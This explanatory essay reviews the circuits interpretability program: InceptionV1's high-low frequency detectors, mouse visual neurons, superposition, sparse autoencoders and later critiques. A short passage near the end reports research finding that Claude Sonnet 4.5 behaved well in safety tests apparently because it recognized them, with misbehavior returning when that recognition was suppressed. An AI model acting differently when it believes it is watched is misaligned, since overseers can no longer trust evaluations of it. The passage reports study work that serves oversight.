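In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues trained copies of another convolutional network, ResNet-18, on a tenth of ImageNet, then trained linear probes on different layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether an image contains a given concept, here a transition from high to low frequency. The probes did better in intermediate layers than in the earliest and latest ones.

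Konz and colleagues considered this consistent with the original work, but the agreement is only approximate. Accuracy was highest on average after the third of ResNet-18's four main stages, which ends nearly three quarters of the way through the network rather than a third. They also used the images that most activated InceptionV1's own detectors as examples. They tested each probe on only 20 images, so each image changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

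A probe might succeed just by noticing boundaries, so as a control they trained other probes to tell the high-low images from images that strongly activate boundary and curve neurons. These probes were right about 75 to 90% of the time, which suggests that ResNet-18 represents something more specific than a boundary.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it or has single neurons for it. The probes did much worse when Konz and colleagues limited them to a few channels. ResNet-18 may therefore spread the concept over many channels, but this conclusion is weak because there were so few images.

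### Two-part neurons in the mouse

The most surprising counterpart comes from mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in the first area of the cortex to process images. They wanted to know how much an image can change while a neuron keeps responding to it, and weren't looking for high-low frequency detectors.

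They showed awake mice 5,100 grayscale photographs from ImageNet and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons with a microscope that detects fluorescence. Overnight they trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image, accounting for the animal's eye movements and running. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, after correction for noise in the recordings.

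The researchers then used this model to synthesize images, as Schubert and colleagues had done with InceptionV1. For each neuron, they made the image with the highest predicted response, and 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while each keeping at least 85% of that response. The next day they showed the images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons to test the model's predictions.

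For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained nearly the same pattern in all 20 images. Ding and colleagues call this part the fixed subfield. The other part, the variable subfield, contained different pieces of what looked like one continuous texture.

The recordings from living mice support this two-part structure. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, below the model's 85%. Ding and colleagues then built new images to match their description, combining a fixed pattern with random pieces of an optimized texture. These drove the neurons at 86% of the level of the varied images, while images made entirely of shifting texture reached only 31%. Both parts were necessary, since blanking the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74% and blanking the variable part reduced it to 33%.

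For most of these tests, the researchers picked neurons that tolerated a lot of variation, but they reported that the findings also held for randomly chosen neurons.

The evidence about spatial frequency, by contrast, comes from the model. Ding and colleagues analyzed images synthesized for 1,200 randomly selected neurons and found that 76.5% of the neurons preferred higher frequencies in the variable part than in the fixed part. They then combined pieces of bird photographs with each neuron's preferred pattern. The predicted response rose with the frequency in the variable part for 64.8% of neurons and fell with the frequency in the fixed part for 79.1%. The effects were weak, with median correlations of 0.09 and −0.14.

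To test for boundaries, they used photographs in which people had outlined a bird, and replaced the bird and the background with gratings, which are regular stripes. They then searched for the image with the highest predicted response for each neuron. That image contained a boundary for 99.1% of neurons. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in the angle of the stripes for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

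Three of the four kinds of image in this test contained boundaries, so a neuron's best image would have one about 75% of the time by chance. The result is still well above that. Simulated versions of the two textbook cell types, which respond to edges between light and dark, mostly preferred a single grating with no boundary (83.3% and 75%), so the method itself is unlikely to produce a preference for boundaries. But the test covered only each neuron's best image, not its responses to more ordinary ones.

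In the University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026), researcher Alexander Ecker stresses that the predicted best images "are not fantasies of our AI model." The recordings justify his claim for the images and for the two-part structure. But the results that most resemble high-low frequency detectors come from grating tests run only in the model. The frequency preference has some indirect support, since images of the kind that show it did excite real neurons. A direct test would vary the frequency on each side while recording from a mouse.

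Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" the detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that brains and machines may share this way of finding boundaries. The resemblance is limited, because InceptionV1's LF-factor responds to low frequencies in general, while the fixed part of a mouse neuron needs a particular pattern in a particular place. When Ding and colleagues replaced that pattern with random pieces of photographs, the responses of living neurons fell to 55%. The variable part is also selective, and replacing its texture with another neuron's reduced the response to 74%.

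The detectors also make up only 15 of the 256 neurons in their layer, while about three quarters of the sampled mouse neurons had the frequency preference to some degree. In the mouse, the preference looks more like a general tendency than the property of a specialized type of cell.

We also know much less about how the mouse neurons get their properties. Ding and colleagues used a map of the connections in one mouse's visual cortex to compare 706 connected pairs of neurons. The receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the one feeding it. They did not trace how a neuron's two parts arise from its inputs, so we still don't know whether the mouse combines unoriented fine-texture and smooth-texture cells as InceptionV1 does.

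## How the circuits program has been judged since

Each high-low frequency detector seems to respond to one feature that people can describe, but many other neurons in InceptionV1 do not. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues gave the example of neuron 55 in mixed4e, several layers after the detectors, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They ruled out the possibility that it responds to some subtle property cats and cars share, because its feature visualizations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called polysemantic neurons like this one "a major challenge for the circuits agenda."

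Weights are much harder to read when neurons are polysemantic, meaning they have several meanings. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them separately. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a network into a larger one with only pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons, and researchers have since tried both.

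### Three features in two neurons

*Zoom In* also suggested how polysemantic neurons arise. One neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no neuron only for cars, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it lets the network use fewer neurons. The arrangement works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

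An invented example shows how this is possible. Two neurons, A and B, have to store three features: cat, dog and car. A cat raises A by 1, a dog raises B by 1, and a car raises both by 1. Three neurons in the next layer read the features back, using only weights, a constant and the usual cutoff at zero.

| In the image | A | B | Cat: max(0, A − B) | Dog: max(0, B − A) | Car: max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
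| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network identifies each object correctly when it appears alone, and its only mistake is to identify a cat and a dog together as a car. If such pairs are rare, the benefit of an extra feature outweighs the occasional error.

Suppose neuron A responds to cats and cars, and neuron B responds to dogs and cars. Someone who studied them one at a time would conclude that both neurons are muddled and that the layer has no car feature, although the layer represents cars with A and B together. A large weight from A to a later neuron would also be ambiguous, because it might be there for cats or for cars. The thread's original claims allowed a feature to be a combination of neurons, but its articles mostly studied neurons one at a time.

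*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. Olah co-wrote the paper, so it is partly the circuits program's revision of its own methods. The team trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they can overlap with little interference. Larger layers have much more room for this, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

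Elhage and colleagues also explained why some neurons are clean. The cutoff at zero acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons, while superposition makes this less likely. Both clean and polysemantic neurons formed in the toy networks. They cite the curve detectors of InceptionV1 as neurons that clearly correspond to features, and their account allows the high-low frequency detectors to be clean too. But they say that clean neurons seem rare in large language models, so success in early vision is little evidence of how well the approach would work elsewhere. They also thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

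*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons don't prove a network has too few neurons for its features. If two features were each spread evenly over the same two neurons, both neurons would be polysemantic even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

### Back to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders

If features are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the right combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as

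x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the list of the layer's activations at one position in the image, and b is a constant. Each d is a learned direction, and each f(x) measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would learn separate directions for A alone, B alone, and A and B together. People still have to work out what each direction means, using synthetic images and photographs.

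In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the five early layers that the Circuits thread had cataloged. To avoid relying on the photographs that activated each feature most strongly, Gorton divided the feature's activation range into ten intervals and looked at photographs from every interval.

The known curve detectors left gaps at some orientations. Gorton found features that respond to curves at the missing orientations, and confirmed this with the same kind of synthetic curves that *Curve Detectors* had used. These features were already in the network, but no single neuron represented them. This is awkward for a study of neuron families, because the curve detectors were probably the best understood neurons in InceptionV1 and the family was still incomplete.

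The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons. Neuron 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into a detector for each curve, plus a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features. The double-curve feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

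*High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists neuron 376 of mixed3b among the object boundary detectors that the fifteen high-low frequency detectors feed. Gorton describes this neuron as responding to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation, so the 2021 label was right but incomplete.

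The preference for one side probably comes from inputs other than the high-low frequency detectors, even though fur is a fine texture. In the 2021 article, neuron 376 has similar weights from detectors that face in opposite directions. Nobody has traced which inputs feed each of the two new features.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents chosen examples, which Gorton believes are typical but doesn't try to prove so. To save computing, Gorton trained on one branch of mixed3a and one of mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. Later experiments on the whole of mixed3b showed that this was wrong for many features, and even the most concentrated one had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch Gorton had studied. The features reported in the paper are still valid, but training on one branch at a time misses others.

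Gorton used the branch of mixed3a with 3 by 3 windows, which contains the high-low frequency detectors, but the paper doesn't report how the autoencoder represented them. A follow-up, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), cites the detectors as an example of rotated copies and then studies the next layer, mixed3b. Its method runs a network on 16 rotations of each image and their mirror images, and learns features across all 32 versions at once. The method automatically sorted features into families much like those people had defined by hand. It also showed that a curve detector matches itself only after a full turn, while a line detector matches itself after half a turn.

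The same test would suit the high-low frequency detectors, since they should behave like the curve detectors. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, and found features for animals in particular poses. No one seems to have published work re-examining the fifteen detectors with these tools, so we don't know whether the family has gaps like those in the curve family, or whether some of the fifteen would split as neuron 376 did.

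### Objections to the method

The Circuits authors identified the problem of superposition themselves. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised a different problem in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, three months before the high-low article. They argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition, and that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is faithful to it. They named *Zoom In* among the works that treat selective neurons as building blocks, so their criticism applies directly to the early vision work.

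One of their examples, which they credit to the researcher Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to images of random static. The image optimized to excite it most may be a plain gray square, so someone who saw only that image would get the texture wrong. Schubert and colleagues had some protection against this mistake because they also used photographs and measured tuning curves.

Leavitt and Morcos also ranked hypotheses by how easily they could be proved wrong. The hypothesis that selective neurons exist is weak, because finding some is little evidence that the network needs them. A strong hypothesis predicts that silencing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival prediction, that removing directions spread over many neurons will reduce accuracy more. A comparable prediction for the high-low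 frequency detectors might be that silencing all fifteen would reduce accuracy most on photographs with blurred backgrounds, but the 2021 article does not include such an ablation.

"Selectivity Considered Harmful" (2020) gave reason to doubt that selective neurons matter. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response differs between categories such as cats and cars. The networks mostly performed about as well with less selectivity, and some performed better. The result doesn't transfer directly to high-low frequency detectors, which respond to an arrangement of textures found in photographs of many categories, but it shows that a neuron can look meaningful and still be dispensable.

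Olah and colleagues had already noted that people judged interpretability work either by benchmarks or by user studies, and they proposed natural science as a third model. Researchers would treat a network like an organism, make empirical claims about it, and drop any that proved false. Olah and colleagues answered the complaint that such work is too qualitative by pointing out that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, and that microscopes had existed for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings made people take them seriously.

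The high-low article partly meets this standard. It described two ways of building the detectors that predicted different weights, and the weights could have matched either one, so its account of how the detectors work was falsifiable. But this doesn't address the complaint about whether the network needs the detectors. The comparison with microscopes doesn't address it either, since many qualitative findings led to nothing further.

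*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that later causal and mechanistic studies do somewhat better, more often stating hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It also finds that current causal methods lack what a fully testable claim requires, including a stable unit to intervene on and clear criteria for failure. These findings are about the newer methods, not the 2021 article.

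Leavitt and Morcos also warned about cherry-picking, whether deliberate or not. How serious this is depends on the claim. Elhage and colleagues explain that some very detailed studies of a few neurons were meant to settle whether any neuron truly detects an understandable property. One well-supported case is enough to show that such neurons exist, even if it was hand-picked. But hand-picked cases can't show that most neurons are like this, which *Zoom In* claimed when it called understandable neurons "the typical case." *Zoom In* based that claim on thousands of hours of looking at neurons, which is real experience but hard for anyone else to check.

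Those thousands of hours are a problem in themselves. Leavitt and Morcos argued that inspecting pictures can't scale to the number of models, images and settings a proper test would have to cover. At one working day for each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons, far less than the high-low frequency detectors got, one person would need around 40 years. Olah and colleagues expected recurring patterns to shorten the work, because someone who understands one family of rotated copies has a head start on the others. Universality would help too. Neither shortens the work enough for modern language models, and researchers have turned to automation instead.

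### From vision to language

In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues credit the Distill articles with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability. In their history, researchers then applied the approach to language models. In 2022 they described induction heads, components that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, and by mid-2024 they were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters.

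The three original ideas all still appear in the survey, which treats features and circuits as foundational concepts and discusses universality as one of the field's core hypotheses. Universality therefore remains in use but unproven.

The single neuron is no longer the standard unit of analysis. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a finding that neurons in one small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. In the crosscoder paper, Gorton wrote that "analysing individual neurons is no longer favoured." Sparse autoencoders made the move away from neurons look promising. *What are polysemantic neurons* reports that in 2023, after Anthropic had used them to extract features from a small language model, Olah called superposition "primarily an engineering problem," though other researchers were more skeptical.

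Some researchers still study neurons but do less of the work by hand. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several AI agents to explain polysemantic neurons in language models. The agents' explanations match the neurons' activations better than explanations written in a single pass.

Researchers have also moved from reading weights by hand to other methods. The Circuits thread sometimes removed the cutoffs at zero to connect distant layers, which gave the wrong answer for the boundary neuron 345. A newer tool, the transcoder, learns to predict a layer's output from its input using a small number of active features. Researchers can then follow connections from feature to feature across the layer without removing the cutoffs. Software can trace many such connections and pick out the ones that matter for a given answer.

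A drawback of studying learned features instead of neurons is that the features come from a second round of training. Barez and colleagues list among the known failures of sparse autoencoders that features can differ when training starts from different random numbers. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors have their limits, but they don't have this problem because neurons are part of the network, and anyone who opens InceptionV1 will find the same neuron 136.

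### Verdicts from 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. They tried to detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A detector built on one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new disguises. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

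The autoencoders did help the team notice flaws in the data, such as formatting differences that revealed the answer. But the team concluded that the method was unlikely to be a major advance and made it a lower priority. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2025 work, had reviewed the Circuits thread warmly in 2021. The two judgments are compatible because the 2025 result concerns sparse autoencoders on a language model, not neurons in InceptionV1.

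Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader case against mechanistic interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by tracking individual molecules. They argue that a modern model takes up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the rare cases where the danger often lies. They describe the returns on a decade of research as "roughly nonexistent." They prefer a top-down approach, which Hendrycks has helped develop, that studies patterns of activity across many neurons.

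This article criticizes feature visualization in vision models because neurons often respond to unrelated things and unselected pictures are often hard to interpret. The trials with people give that criticism some support. But the article doesn't discuss the wiring of circuits in InceptionV1, and its argument about size applies to explaining a whole model, not fifteen neurons. Its strongest evidence on scale comes from a language model. A DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

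In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for more interpretability research and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He pointed out that some decisions legally require an explanation, and that models find patterns in DNA and proteins that people can't yet learn from. These are good reasons to want the research to succeed, but they don't show that it will succeed.

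*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose journal version appeared in September 2025, lists unsolved problems in the field. It was written largely by people who work on those problems, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups. The DeepMind team referred readers to it for further faults of sparse autoencoders. It criticizes methods in general and doesn't single out the high-low article.

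By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had gone further and given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It now wanted every project's value to be shown on a task with a measurable result. Nanda (2025) presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons.

Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehavior in certain safety tests, apparently because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Without needing a full account of the model, researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, and misbehavior reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

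The DeepMind team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own, though it didn't rule out that such work could succeed with more time. The team's post is about language models, but it rejects as a priority the Circuits thread's original aim of understanding an entire network. It gives no reason to doubt particular findings about small circuits.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that real understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on when something unexpected happens. Gao pointed to work on circuit sparsity, in which researchers train language models with most of their weights set to zero, so that each part has few connections to trace. This is close to the second hope in *Zoom In*, that researchers could train networks to be easier to read.

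Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six directions for the field. They ask whether understanding how models work makes those models safer, and say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods can handle the failures that other safety tests miss. They also warn that a partial or wrong explanation can give people false confidence.
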